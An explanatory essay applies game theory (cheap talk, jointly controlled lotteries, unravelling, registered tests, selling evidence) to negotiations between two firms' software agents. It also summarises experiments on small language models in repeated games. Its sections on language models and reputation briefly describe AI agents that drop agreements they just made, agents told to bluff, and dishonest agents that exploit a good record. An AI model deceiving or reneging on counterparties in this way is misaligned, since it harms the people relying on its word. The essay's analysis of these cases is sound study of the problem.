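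If the customer's plant manager also knows how much testing time the job needs, Brook can question the manager and Arden separately and reserve no time if their answers differ. When both want at least as much time as the job needs, neither gains by being the only one to lie. But they could still agree on a false answer beforehand, and an honest mistake by either one would leave the project with no testing time.

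### What a longer conversation can add

*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists more extensive communication as a remedy, along with consulting more experts and writing contracts. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even when only one side is better informed, so talking for longer can help even when Brook has no private information to contribute. It also characterises the equilibrium payoffs such conversations can produce in two-person games of this kind.

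Brook contributes randomness through a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which both agents send a random message at the same moment and the combination decides what happens next. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) gives the simplest case. Each agent picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, and they follow one plan if the numbers match and another if they differ. As long as one agent picks at random, each plan has a probability of one-half whatever the other does, so neither agent can bias the result.

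Other probabilities are just as easy. For a chance of 5/9, each agent picks a number from 0 to 8, they add the two and divide by nine, and a remainder of 0 to 4 counts as a win. The agents have to send their numbers simultaneously, because an agent that saw the other's number first could choose the result. Software can prevent this by requiring both agents to submit sealed numbers before either is opened, and by imposing a fixed penalty on an agent that refuses to open its own.

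Krishna and Morgan's 2004 paper *The art of conversation* uses such a lottery to improve on Crawford and Sobel's result. For the testing schedule, the conversation would run as follows.

1. Arden's agent says whether it needs more than 20 days. If it doesn't, Brook reserves 10.
2. If it does, the agents hold a lottery with a 5/9 chance of another question.
3. If they win, Arden's agent says whether it needs more than 40 days, and Brook reserves 30 or 70. If they lose, Brook reserves 60.

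The uncertainty keeps the first answer honest. Suppose Arden needs exactly 20 days and so wants 30. If the second question always followed, Arden could get exactly 30 by saying "more than 20" and then "not more than 40", so it would never admit to a short job. If the second question never followed, saying "more than 20" would bring 60 days, which is much too long. Arden is indifferent when the loss from admitting the truth equals the expected loss from claiming more:

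0.2² = 5/9 × 0 + 4/9 × 0.3²

Both sides equal 0.04. Brook's expected loss is now

[0.2³ + 5/9 × (0.2³ + 0.6³) + 4/9 × 0.8³] ÷ 12 = 0.0300.

The improvement from 0.0308 is less than 3%, which is unlikely to justify building a lottery for two firms with a ten-day disagreement. More rounds wouldn't add to it. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that for biases below 1/8, Krishna and Morgan's two rounds do as well as the best mediator whose recommendations aren't binding.

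The lottery also gives the agents a reason to cheat together. When it ends the conversation, asking the second question anyway would cut Brook's expected loss at that point from 0.053 to 0.023, and Arden's by the same amount. But if Arden expects them to carry on, it no longer has a reason to answer the first question honestly. In the theory, both agents treat any further messages as meaningless, but in practice the software should close the channel.

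Longer conversations matter more when interests are further apart. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies conversations in which, at each step, one of the sender's two possible messages or one of two lottery results ends the talk. It shows that for middling biases, every extra round improves the best result this kind of conversation can achieve.

| Cushion Arden wants | One message | Several rounds | Mediator with no power to bind |
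|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12.5 days | Informative | Slightly better | No better than two rounds |
| 12.5 to 25 days | Informative | Better | Better still |
| 25 to about 35 days | Useless | Informative | Better still |
| About 35 to 50 days | Useless | Useless in the conversations Chen and colleagues studied | Informative |
| Over 50 days | Useless | Useless | Useless |

The mediator helps by adding noise. It sometimes recommends the same number of days for different reports, which makes exaggeration riskier. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator that only relayed or censored Arden's report would achieve nothing, because Arden could leave out the same details without it.

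Most of Brook's remaining loss arises because it cannot promise how it will use the answer. According to Goltsman and colleagues, the best binding rule would give Arden whatever it asks for, up to 90 days. Brook's expected loss would then be 0.0087, less than a third of the lowest loss that conversation can achieve, but such a rule requires a commitment device.

### What both sides have to expect

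All these results describe what the agents can achieve if each correctly expects the other to play its part. There is always another equilibrium in which Arden's agent sends random messages and Brook ignores them, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Sobel and Crawford argued informally that the most informative equilibrium was the natural one to focus on. Wolitzky describes a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008 to support this choice. The test rejects any equilibrium in which the sender with the lowest type would gain by proving its type if it could.

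When Arden needs no testing, it wants 10 days. If Brook ignores all messages, it reserves 50 days, so Arden would rather prove that it needs none and get none. This equilibrium therefore fails the test. In the two-range equilibrium, Arden gets 15 days, which is closer to 10 than zero is, so that equilibrium passes.

Publishing the form helps two companies' agents choose the same equilibrium, which an argument about which one is natural can't ensure. If the form's only options are "under 30 days" and "30 days or more", both agents know which distinction they are supposed to make, and Arden has no reason to choose the false one.

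The theory also assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs about how long testing might take, and that Brook knows Arden's bias. Suppose Brook thinks the bias is ten days but it is really twenty. Arden's agent will then say "30 days or more" whenever it needs more than 20, while Brook still reserves 15 or 65. Brook's expected loss rises from 0.031 to 0.046. Firms that have never dealt with each other are likely to make such mistakes. Aumann and Hart's theorem also covers only a finite number of types and actions, so, as Chen and colleagues note, it doesn't formally apply to examples like this one, where θ can take any value between 0 and 1.

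### What language models do with cheap talk

The theory describes agents that calculate their interests correctly. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) in repeated games where two copies of a model each chose A or B every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores higher with B whatever the other agent does, but both score higher if they both choose A than if they both choose B. In Snowdrift, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of the other agent, in Stag Hunt by matching it, and in Harmony by always choosing A.

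In half of the pairs, each agent could also send one short sentence before choosing. The software held back the first message until the second was ready, so neither agent could reply to the other or see its choice in advance. The researchers told the agents that messages weren't binding and that a counterpart might not follow through. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. The researchers framed the games in six ways, including business, friendship and diplomacy, and ran 19,200 pairs.

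The main finding is that agents changed their choice from one round to the next less often with messages (18.9% of the time) than without them (63.8%). With messages, they also chose A together more often and scored more points.

| Game | Points each if both choose A / both choose B | If they differ: A gets / B gets | Rounds where both chose A, without → with messages | Average points per round |
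|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 42% → 72% | 2.34 → 2.74 |
| Snowdrift | 3 / 0 | 1 / 5 | 48% → 75% | 2.25 → 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 56% → 83% | 3.38 → 4.37 |
| Harmony | 5 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 58% → 83% | 3.40 → 4.43 |

The effect varied widely between models. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier. Five became less steady, all in the friendship or teamwork framings.

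Qwen and Granite improved so much partly because they had played strangely without messages. More than nine in ten Qwen agents switched between A and B after every round, even in Harmony, where there is never a reason to choose B. The games always listed A before B, and the researchers didn't test whether reversing the order would change this. Messages may therefore have corrected a quirk of small models that stronger negotiating agents don't share.

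The content of the messages did not fully explain their effect either. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message just before the choice. The real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, starting with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but when the same sentences appeared as the partner's message, switching rose by 8.2 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message.

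The experiment doesn't show whether models keep their promises. The researchers instructed agents not to reveal which action they would choose, so the agents made few promises, and the researchers report no measure of whether choices matched messages. The resource game that Yao and colleagues ran gives better evidence, because some agents dropped agreements they had just made. So an agent can be sincere when it makes an offer and still not keep to it.

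Lorè and colleagues report in their review that, in experiments with people, senders reveal more than the theory predicts, while recipients sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes too little. Researchers are still studying whether language models do the same. A protocol that assumes perfectly calculating agents could therefore be wrong about both senders and recipients.

### Honest agents and honest incentives

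Brook could get the truth if Arden's developer has trained its agent not to lie, or if the protocol makes lying unprofitable. These safeguards protect Brook in different circumstances.

Take the delivery question in the case where Arden gains by saying yes regardless. Suppose 60% of firms can deliver on time, and let *h* be the share of agents that tell the truth even when it costs them a deal. Honest agents of firms that can't deliver say no, and everyone else says yes. The chance that a "yes" is true is then

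0.6 ÷ [0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − *h*)].

If no agents are honest, this is 60%, the same as before Brook asked. If half are honest, it is 75%. If Brook needs to be 80% sure before it goes on, at least 62.5% of agents have to be honest, and Brook has to know that the share is at least that high.

If Arden's agent is honest because of its training, it will be as truthful with a stranger as with Brook. But that training won't help Brook if its next counterpart uses a different model, or the same model with instructions to bluff. Training also can't stop a firm from lying to its own agent. If Arden enters a false testing time in its records, an honest agent will pass it on without knowing it is false.

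Incentives can still work after a change of model, because they depend on what the firms gain and lose. But the new counterpart must have roughly the interests the designer assumed, as the example of the mistaken bias shows, and it must act on them. An agent that keeps choosing B in Harmony isn't responding to its payoffs, so a rule that rewards truth more than lying may not affect it either.

The two approaches can support each other. Wolitzky explains that a small cost of lying, or a small chance that the sender is honest and the recipient trusting, helps rule out the uninformative equilibrium, provided that a larger report never means less than a smaller one. A little honesty from training might therefore help agents settle on a useful convention even when most of them are self-interested.

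Arden would also benefit if its agent couldn't lie and Brook knew this. With two credible messages, Arden's expected loss is 0.0408, which is Brook's loss plus 0.01 for the missing cushion. If the agent always gave the exact number and Brook believed it, Arden would lose only the 0.01. Arden therefore has good reason to prove that its agent is honest, but the agent's own assurance can't prove this because it is also cheap talk.

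### When reputation makes the truth worthwhile

An answer that Brook can't check today may be easy to check later. If Arden expects more business from firms that will hear about a lie, it has to weigh that business against what the lie would gain. Let *g* be the gain from one lie, *v* the value of each later deal that it would lose if caught, *d* the chance that the lie comes to light, and *p* the chance, after each deal, that there will be another. Arden can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) later deals, so honesty pays if

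*g* ≤ *d* × *v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the original negotiation, Arden could gain $15,000 by padding its reservation value, and an honest deal was worth $45,000 to it.

| Chance of another deal | Expected later deals | How often lies must come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | Even 100% isn't enough |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.7% |

These thresholds may be harder to meet than they look, because a padded reservation value may never come to light. Brook won't see Arden's accounts before or after the deal, whereas a false promise about delivery becomes obvious in the ninth month. Reputation therefore works best for claims that later events confirm or contradict, so a designer does better to ask "When will the sensors arrive?" than "How busy is your factory?"

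The threat of losing business is weaker when lies are discovered late. If Arden can tell the same lie in three more deals before the first one is discovered, it gains $60,000 instead of $15,000 before losing any business.

A good record is also weak evidence that an agent will be honest when it could gain more by lying. With an 80% chance of another deal and certain detection, Arden's reputation is worth 4 × $45,000 = $180,000. Arden will protect that reputation when a lie would gain $15,000 but not when one would gain $500,000. A dishonest agent can build a good record on small deals and then exploit it on a large one, so the protocol should limit how much depends on any unchecked answer.

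If Brook expects to deal with Arden only once, other firms need a way to learn what happened, such as a shared record. Brook is a rival and might gain by accusing Arden falsely, so the record needs some supporting evidence. It should also track the firm rather than the agent, because an agent is easy to rename. A new firm could still be a cover for an old one, so newcomers might have to leave a deposit larger than what they could gain by lying. If a firm replaces its agent's model, the firm's incentives stay the same, but its old record is weak evidence of how the new agent will behave.

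Repetition can support cooperation even without a public record. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Lorè and colleagues used, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains two points in that round, but loses two in every later round if the partner defects from then on. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least one-half. The agents didn't know when the game would end, so messages may have helped them settle on an outcome that repetition already made possible.

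The models also responded to messages differently depending on what the partner had just done. Lorè and colleagues gave each model a cooperative or selfish message after a round in which the partner had chosen A or B. When the partner had chosen A, Gemma's expected switching was 11.9 points higher after the selfish message than after the cooperative one. When the partner had chosen B, it was 24.3 points lower. All four models showed some interaction of this kind, though it was weak in Qwen. This suggests that a partner's past behaviour can affect how models respond to its claims, but the test varied only the latest action, while a reputation covers many deals.

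Agents also make honest mistakes, so permanently banning a firm for one wrong answer would be too harsh. An honest agent that gets one answer in twenty wrong has a 60% chance of completing ten deals without an error. A temporary ban can be enough to deter lying. If there is an 80% chance of another deal and half of all lies are discovered, a ban from just the next deal costs a liar 0.5 × 0.8 × $45,000 = $18,000 on average, more than the $15,000 it gained.

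## Using evidence and choosing when to show it

Brook wouldn't have to wait nine months to catch a false promise if Arden's agent could prove its answer immediately. Software agents can prove their answers to each other in several ways.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential, such as an auditor's letter with a digital signature | Who issued the statement, and that nobody has altered it | Whether the issuer was right, or has since withdrawn it |
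| Log, such as a record of what the factory's machines did | What the system recorded and when, if an outsider keeps a copy | Anything that never reached the log |
| Test result | How the sensors performed in that test | Other tests and other conditions |
| Cryptographic proof about data | That a stored figure meets a condition, such as "below $450,000", without revealing the figure | Whether the figure was true when Arden entered it |

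The theory of verifiable disclosure assumes evidence that can't be false, and everything in the table falls a little short of that. Legal penalties can partly make up for this. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) lists penalties for perjury and false advertising among the things that make a statement credible, along with documents and visible features of a product. A signed claim from Arden that its sensors work below freezing doesn't prove that they do, but it gives Brook grounds to sue if they don't.

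### Why silence looks bad

Suppose Brook is buying sensors from Arden and will pay whatever it expects them to be worth. The sensors are worth $90,000 if they are excellent, $60,000 if they are good and $30,000 if they are poor. Arden knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. Brook initially thinks the three levels are equally likely.

If Arden never disclosed the sensors' quality, Brook would pay the average, $60,000. A firm with excellent sensors would then prefer to prove their quality and collect $90,000. Once Brook expects this, it infers from silence that the sensors are good or poor, and offers only $45,000. A firm with good sensors then does better by proving their quality and collecting $60,000. Only a firm with poor sensors still stays silent, so Brook offers $30,000 for unproven sensors.

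This process is called *unravelling*. Every type except the worst prefers to disclose, so silence identifies the worst type. Brook therefore learns the quality even though disclosure is voluntary. A *decline* message hides very little when evidence is free and Brook knows that Arden has it.

### What stops the unravelling

Brook may not know whether Arden has any evidence. Suppose half of all firms have never had their sensors tested and don't know the quality themselves. A firm with a poor result can then pass for an untested one. If only firms with poor results hide them, the sensors of silent firms are worth $52,500 on average. A firm with good sensors therefore still proves it, while a firm with poor ones gains $22,500 by hiding its result. Untested firms lose out because they receive $52,500 for sensors worth $60,000 on average. A shared record of which firms have been tested would remove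 the doubt, even without the results.

Proof may also be expensive. If it costs $20,000, a firm with excellent sensors still buys it, but whether a firm with good sensors should do so depends on how Brook interprets silence. Proving good quality nets the firm $40,000, which is less than the $45,000 Brook pays if Brook takes silence to mean "good or poor", but more than the $30,000 Brook pays if Brook takes it to mean "poor". Each interpretation is correct once firms act on it, so both are equilibria. The protocol can settle which one applies by stating which claims should come with proof.

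Evidence that reveals too much deters disclosure, just as expensive evidence does. Suppose the only proof of quality is a test file that also exposes Arden's design, which would cost Arden $50,000 in later bids. Even a firm with excellent sensors nets only $40,000 by proving their quality, less than the $45,000 or more it gets by staying silent. So no firm discloses, just as the strong country kept the inspectors out. If a $5,000 cryptographic proof could establish the quality without revealing the file, the unravelling would start again.

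A recipient can also discourage disclosure by using it to take the whole gain. Suppose now that Brook has the evidence, which proves how much a sensor is worth to it. Arden has a spare sensor and names a take-it-or-leave-it price. If Arden knows only that the value to Brook is between $0 and $100,000, with every value equally likely, it does best by asking $50,000. If the sensor is worth $80,000 to Brook, staying silent leaves Brook $30,000 ahead, while proving the exact value would lead Arden to charge $80,000 and leave Brook with no gain.

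Vague evidence can still help here. If the sensor is worth less than $50,000 to Brook, its agent can prove only that, and Arden will ask $25,000. Some sales then go through that would otherwise have failed. Arden's expected revenue rises from $25,000 to $31,250, and Brook's expected gain rises from $12,500 to $15,625. If the sensor were worth $80,000 to Brook, its agent couldn't offer the same proof, because the claim would be false.

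Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) prove in *From Design to Disclosure* that when the sender never strictly gains from revealing everything, as here, voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any outcome the sender could reach by committing beforehand to a rule about what to reveal. But some of those outcomes are bad, and in their insurance application, some equilibria leave customers worse off than if they couldn't disclose anything. They mention that the US Congress had a similar worry in 2008, when it barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. A designer can do the equivalent by leaving a field off the form, so that nobody can draw conclusions from a blank.

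Unravelling may also fail because the recipient has only a few possible responses, as is common when a stage ends in a yes-or-no decision. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer takes it with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 0.75, takes it alone if she expects at least 0.5, and otherwise buys nothing. Suppose the seller profits only from the add-on. Whenever the quality is above 0.5, he can prove that and reveal nothing more. The buyer then expects a quality of 0.75 and takes the add-on. A seller whose quality is 0.95 has no reason to prove more, because he already sells the add-on. A seller whose quality is 0.55 also sells it, although the buyer would have declined it if she had known the true quality.

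A group can also combine separate ranges of quality. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, he does best by sending the same message for qualities between about 0.25 and 0.31 as for those above 0.69. Full revelation is also an equilibrium in these games, so Brook won't necessarily lose. It can improve its chances by making its response more flexible, for instance by paying a little more for each extra point of proven quality.

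Finally, some recipients don't draw the inference. An agent that treats a blank field as uninformative would pay $60,000 for poor sensors. Brook can easily fix this in software by giving its agent a rule about what each blank implies.

### Delaying the proof

An agent with evidence can choose when to show it as well as what to show. In Forges and Koessler's leading example, an expert knows whether the world is in state X or state Y. A decision-maker thinks the two states are equally likely and must choose one of five actions. Each cell in the table gives the expert's payoff, then the decision-maker's.

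| Action | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 9 | 5, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 10 | 6, 0 |

The decision-maker's best action depends on how likely she thinks X is. She chooses action 1 below 20%, action 2 from 20% to 40%, action 3 from 40% to 60%, action 4 from 60% to 80%, and action 5 above 80%. If the expert says nothing, she takes action 3, the safe choice, which gives him a payoff of 0 and her a payoff of 7.

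The sender can't influence the receiver by talking without proof. If she believed him, she would take action 5 when he said "X" and action 1 when he said "Y". Telling the truth would then earn him 2 in state X and 1 in state Y, while lying would earn him 5 and 6. He would lie in both states, so she ignores what he says. Even a long conversation or a mediator can't change this.

Suppose he can prove the state. If she takes action 3 whenever he withholds the proof, his best choice is to provide it. He then gets 2 in state X and 1 in state Y, and she gets 10 in both.

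With only one message, the expert can do slightly better by sometimes keeping quiet. He proves the state one time in three when it is X and never when it is Y. If he is silent, she is 40% confident of X and indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If she then takes action 2 with probability ⅔, his expected payoff from silence is ⅔ × 3 = 2. Proof would also give him 2 in state X, but only 1 in state Y. Her expected payoff is 7.5. This is the expert's best equilibrium with a single message.

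Spreading the exchange over three steps raises his payoff to 3 in both states.

1. He makes an unproven claim, "probably X" or "probably Y", chosen at random so that it points to the true state three times in four.
2. If he claimed Y, she takes action 2 and they stop. If he claimed X, they hold a jointly controlled lottery with even odds, which neither can bias.
3. On heads, she takes action 4. On tails, he proves the state and she takes action 5 or action 1, whichever suits it.

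The incentives are easiest to check from the end. After tails, he provides proof because it earns him 2 or 1, while silence would lead her to choose action 3 and earn him nothing. After heads, she is 75% confident of X and chooses action 4, which gives her an expected 7.75, compared with 7.5 for action 5 and 7 for action 3. He doesn't want to offer proof then, since action 4 earns him 4 in state X and 5 in state Y.

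Claiming X is therefore worth (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to him in state X and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in state Y. After a claim of Y, she is 25% confident of X, and her best response is action 2, which is worth 7.75 to her and 3 to him in both states. Since both claims are worth the same to him, he is willing to choose between them at random in the agreed proportions. Proving the state immediately would give him only 2 or 1.

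| Arrangement | Expert in state X | Expert in state Y | Decision-maker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Full proof at once | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Expert's best single message | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Three steps | 3 | 3 | 8.3125 |

The decision-maker's 8.3125 is the weighted average of 7.75 in the three-quarters of cases that end without proof and 10 in the rest. She does better than with silence but gets almost 1.7 less than with full proof at once. The expert likes the delay because it usually lets him avoid proving anything.

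If Arden proposes a protocol that delays evidence, Brook should therefore ask what it would get by insisting on proof first. In this example, the delay benefits the informed side even though there is no sensitive file to protect. In other cases, a delay may have a good reason, such as keeping such a file from a counterpart that might walk away.

Brook could also bargain over the first step. The three-step plan works for any opening claim that is right between 60% and 80% of the time, because the decision-maker's best actions stay the same. Within that range, a more accurate claim helps her without leaving the expert worse off. She gets 7.75 at 60% and 8.5 at 80%, while he gets 3 throughout.

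In a revised version of the paper, Forges and Koessler also require the decision-maker to respond sensibly to anything she might see, including unexpected moves. Silence fails this test because it is an equilibrium only if she would still take action 3 after seeing proof of the state. The three-step plan passes, but it depends on both sides knowing all the payoffs in the table, and Arden and Brook probably wouldn't know them all.

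### Showing only the good results

A genuine test result can mislead when the recipient doesn't see the tests that went badly. Suppose a sound sensor passes a cold-weather test 90% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time. If Brook thinks both are equally likely, a pass in a single agreed test makes Brook 90% sure that the sensor is sound. But if Arden can run the test twenty times in private and show only the best result, a faulty sensor will produce at least one pass 88% of the time, so seeing a pass leaves Brook only 53% sure.

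*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) examines how this suspicion affects the sender. The sender publicly commits to a first test and shows its result. It can then run more tests in private and show only the results it likes. The recipient doesn't know how many tests the sender can run.

In one of their examples, the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the recipient's action. These could be Arden's profits from no order, a trial order and a full order. Brook places a trial order if the chance that the sensors suit the plant is at least one-third, and a full order if it is at least two-thirds.

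If 120 firms were in Arden's position, 30 would have suitable sensors. Arden's ideal test is lenient, so all 30 suitable firms would pass, along with 60 unsuitable ones. A firm that passed would then have a one-in-three chance of being suitable, which is just enough for a trial order. Ninety firms would get one, for an average profit of 1.5.

Now suppose that half of the firms can privately run a second, decisive test. Fifteen suitable firms run it, show the result and win full orders. Another 75 firms have only a pass on the first test to show. Just 15 of those, or 20%, are suitable, so Brook stops giving them trial orders. The average profit across all 120 firms falls to 0.375, and the firms that lose most include suitable ones that could not run the second test.

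A stricter public test would avoid the problem. If the 30 suitable firms pass along with only 15 unsuitable ones, a firm that passes has a two-in-three chance of being suitable and earns a full order. A firm that passes can't gain from further tests, and a firm that fails has nothing good to find, so Brook has no reason to suspect either of hiding results. The average profit is 1.125, which is less than Arden's ideal but more than the 0.75 it would get from a test that revealed everything.

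Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving the truth to a recipient who holds it. The sender here always wants a higher action. In such settings, if the sender's ideal test produces only credible beliefs, it can get its ideal payoff in some equilibrium, however uncertain the recipient is about hidden tests. If the ideal test produces any belief that isn't credible, the sender can't get that payoff when there is enough uncertainty about how many tests it can run.

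Hidden tests cause harm only when Brook doesn't know how many Arden could have run. If Brook knows that Arden can run at most three extra tests, Arden can run all three and show every result, which proves that it has hidden nothing. This works even if the extra tests are uninformative.

This suggests that a protocol should count a test result only if the sender registered the test before running it and the recipient can account for every registered test. In practice, the protocol could require the following.

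1. Before any run, Arden's agent enters in a shared record what it will test, how many runs it will make, what counts as a pass and when the results are due.
2. Brook or an independent tester then sets the exact conditions, so that Arden can't submit a result it already has.
3. Arden reports every run, including failures and runs it abandoned, and a missing result counts as a failure.
4. The form has no field for unregistered results.

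The last requirement also excludes honest evidence that Arden happened to find later, though Arden could register a fresh test to confirm it. A firm limit on the number of tests would be less restrictive, but Brook can rarely be sure that one exists. Arden may have a limited number of physical sensors to test in a freezer, while a software test can cost almost nothing to repeat.

Registration also needs enforcement. Drug companies must register some clinical trials in advance and report the results. But Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre in which only 40.9% of 4,209 trials met the one-year deadline for reporting to the US regulator. Counting a late result as a failure would give Arden a stronger motive to report on time than an unenforced rule would.

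Arden has as much reason as Brook to want the register. When hidden tests can be decisive and Brook thinks there might be any number of them, in one possible equilibrium Arden reveals everything at the start, because Brook would assume the worst if Arden revealed any less. Brook then learns everything it could want, but Arden loses the benefit of showing partial evidence that Brook would believe.

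### When the tester sets the price

If Arden has to buy its evidence, the pressure to disclose can enrich whoever sells the evidence. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) describes a landowner who wants to sell a plot to competing builders. The plot is worth 1 if the ground is stable and 0 if not, and everyone, including the owner, puts the chance of stability at 3/4. An engineer offers to sell the owner a report on the ground. The builders can't see whether she has bought it, and she can hide a bad result.

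If no report were for sale, she would receive 3/4. But if one is for sale and the builders assume she hasn't bought it, she can buy it secretly, show it if it is good, and hide it and still collect 3/4 if it is bad. That raises her expected price by 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. She is therefore sure to buy at any fee below 3/16, and the builders come to expect this. The average price of the land then returns to 3/4, because builders pay what plots are worth on average. She still pays the fee, so she would be better off if the report didn't exist.

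The engineer can charge more by splitting the report in two. Suppose the ground is unstable only if it both contains sinkholes and is poorly compacted, and each has a probability of one-half. He sells a report on each for just under 1/8. The owner gains 1/8 by secretly buying one more report, whatever the builders believe she has bought, so she buys both, paying nearly 1/4 in total. As he splits the report into more and smaller parts, the amount he can be sure of earning rises towards about 0.35.

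Splitting the report in two doesn't always help the engineer. If a taller building needs ground that is both free of sinkholes and well compacted, he may suspect that an owner who shows only one good report is hiding a bad one. Two reports then guarantee him 3/16, the same as a single report would.

Offering Arden and Brook many optional certificates could leave both firms paying for ones they don't need. The engineer can charge the owner because her purchases are secret. If the builders could see that she had bought no reports, they would have no reason to think she was hiding one, and she could sell at 3/4 without paying him. The record that exposes hidden tests would therefore also protect a firm that doesn't want to pay for unnecessary ones.

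### Selling evidence in pieces

Sometimes the evidence is what the recipient wants to buy. If Arden shows Brook its proof first, Brook has no reason to pay, and if Brook pays first, Arden may send nothing. Even quoting a price can be risky because, as *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (2012) points out, a price based on what the seller knows reveals some of it, and a buyer can take that information and leave. One remedy, which *Reselling Information* (2020) attributes to Anton and Yao, is for the seller to commit to selling the idea to the buyer's competitors if the buyer takes it without paying.

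In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) propose gradual release. An agent who may or may not be competent can prove her competence to a firm that is considering hiring her. They show when she does best by giving away part of the proof at the start and selling the rest in small pieces.

Suppose Brook would earn $100,000 by hiring Arden for a project if Arden is competent, and lose $100,000 if it isn't. Brook puts the chance of competence at 25%, so it won't hire Arden without evidence. A decisive test is therefore worth 0.25 × $100,000 = $25,000 to Brook. If Arden can charge the full value of each test but has to collect the money before running it, Arden earns $25,000 from a single decisive test whether or not it is competent, because it keeps the fee even if it fails.

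Now suppose Arden first offers a free test that competent firms always pass and incompetent firms pass one time in three. A pass raises Brook's estimate of the chance that Arden is competent to 50%, at which point a decisive test is worth $50,000. A competent Arden always reaches the decisive test, but an incompetent one usually fails the first.

Arden can also split the paid part into two tests. It first charges $33,300 for a test like the free one, which raises Brook's estimate to 75% if Arden passes. It then charges $25,000 for a decisive test.

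| How Arden sells the proof | Competent Arden receives | Incompetent Arden receives, on average | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sale | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Free test, then one sale | $50,000 | $16,700 | $25,000 |
| Free test, then two sales | $58,300 | $13,900 | $25,000 |
| Free test, then very many small sales | About $69,300 | About $10,200 | $25,000 |

A competent seller earns less by selling everything at once because an impostor would earn just as much. Selling in pieces moves money from incompetent sellers to competent ones, since only a seller that keeps passing collects the later payments. The average payment doesn't change, and Brook pays the full value of what it learns in every row. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, make the same qualification about Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, where a seller who doesn't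 yet know whether she is competent is indifferent between selling gradually and selling everything at once.

The average payment does rise if the buyer and seller start with different beliefs. In an example from Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, a manager is 90% sure he knows whether his firm's data is vulnerable or safe, so he would pay only 0.1 for certainty, on a scale where the right decision is worth 1. The seller thinks the odds are even. She gives him a free test that either makes him certain he is right or reduces his confidence to 50%, in which case he will pay 0.5 for the full answer. He puts the chance of that at 20%, so he still expects to pay 0.1. She puts it at 5/9 and expects to earn about 0.28. If her belief is closer to the truth, he will on average pay far more than he planned. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that banning free samples can protect buyers in such cases. For the same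 reason, a firm could give its agent a spending limit for the whole exchange.

Small pieces also reduce the amount Brook risks. With two paid sales, it never pays more than $33,300 before seeing a result, instead of $50,000. The last step is still a weak point, as it was when the two firms swapped failure records, so they could have a third party hold the payment until the evidence arrives. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that an agent selling alone can capture only part of the value of her information, and a third party lets her extract the maximum surplus.

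## Making each disclosure depend on the other side's

Arden and Brook could each prove their costs, but neither wants to go first. Conditional disclosure removes the advantage of going second. Arden's agent proves Arden's costs only if Brook's agent has bound itself to prove Brook's costs and to split the gain in an agreed way.

### What unprovable values cost

When a buyer and a seller can't prove what a deal is worth to them, some worthwhile trades will fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their proof covers any bargaining procedure that either side can refuse to join and that no outsider subsidises. It assumes that the two ranges of possible values overlap and that every value in them can occur.

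The joint project is a trade of this kind. Arden needs $470,000 of the $1,000,000, so it can pay up to $530,000 for software that Brook will supply for $440,000 or more. Suppose each firm thinks the other's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $600,000. If we count in units of $200,000, the gain *g* from a worthwhile deal lies between 0 and 1, and larger gains are rarer, with a density of 1 − *g*. Completing every worthwhile deal would produce an average gain of

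∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 0 to 1 = 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure completes a deal only when the gain is at least 1/4. The integral then starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) gives this as 84.4% of the maximum. Arden and Brook would gain an average of $28,100 per negotiation instead of $33,300. Every project that would gain them less than $50,000 fails. These are the least valuable of the worthwhile projects, but they make up 44% of them.

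A subsidy could fix this, but it would have to be as large as the gain from the deal itself, which averages 1/6. An agent reports honestly if it receives the whole gain that its report makes possible. Both agents would need to receive that gain, but the deal produces it only once, so an outsider would have to pay the same amount again.

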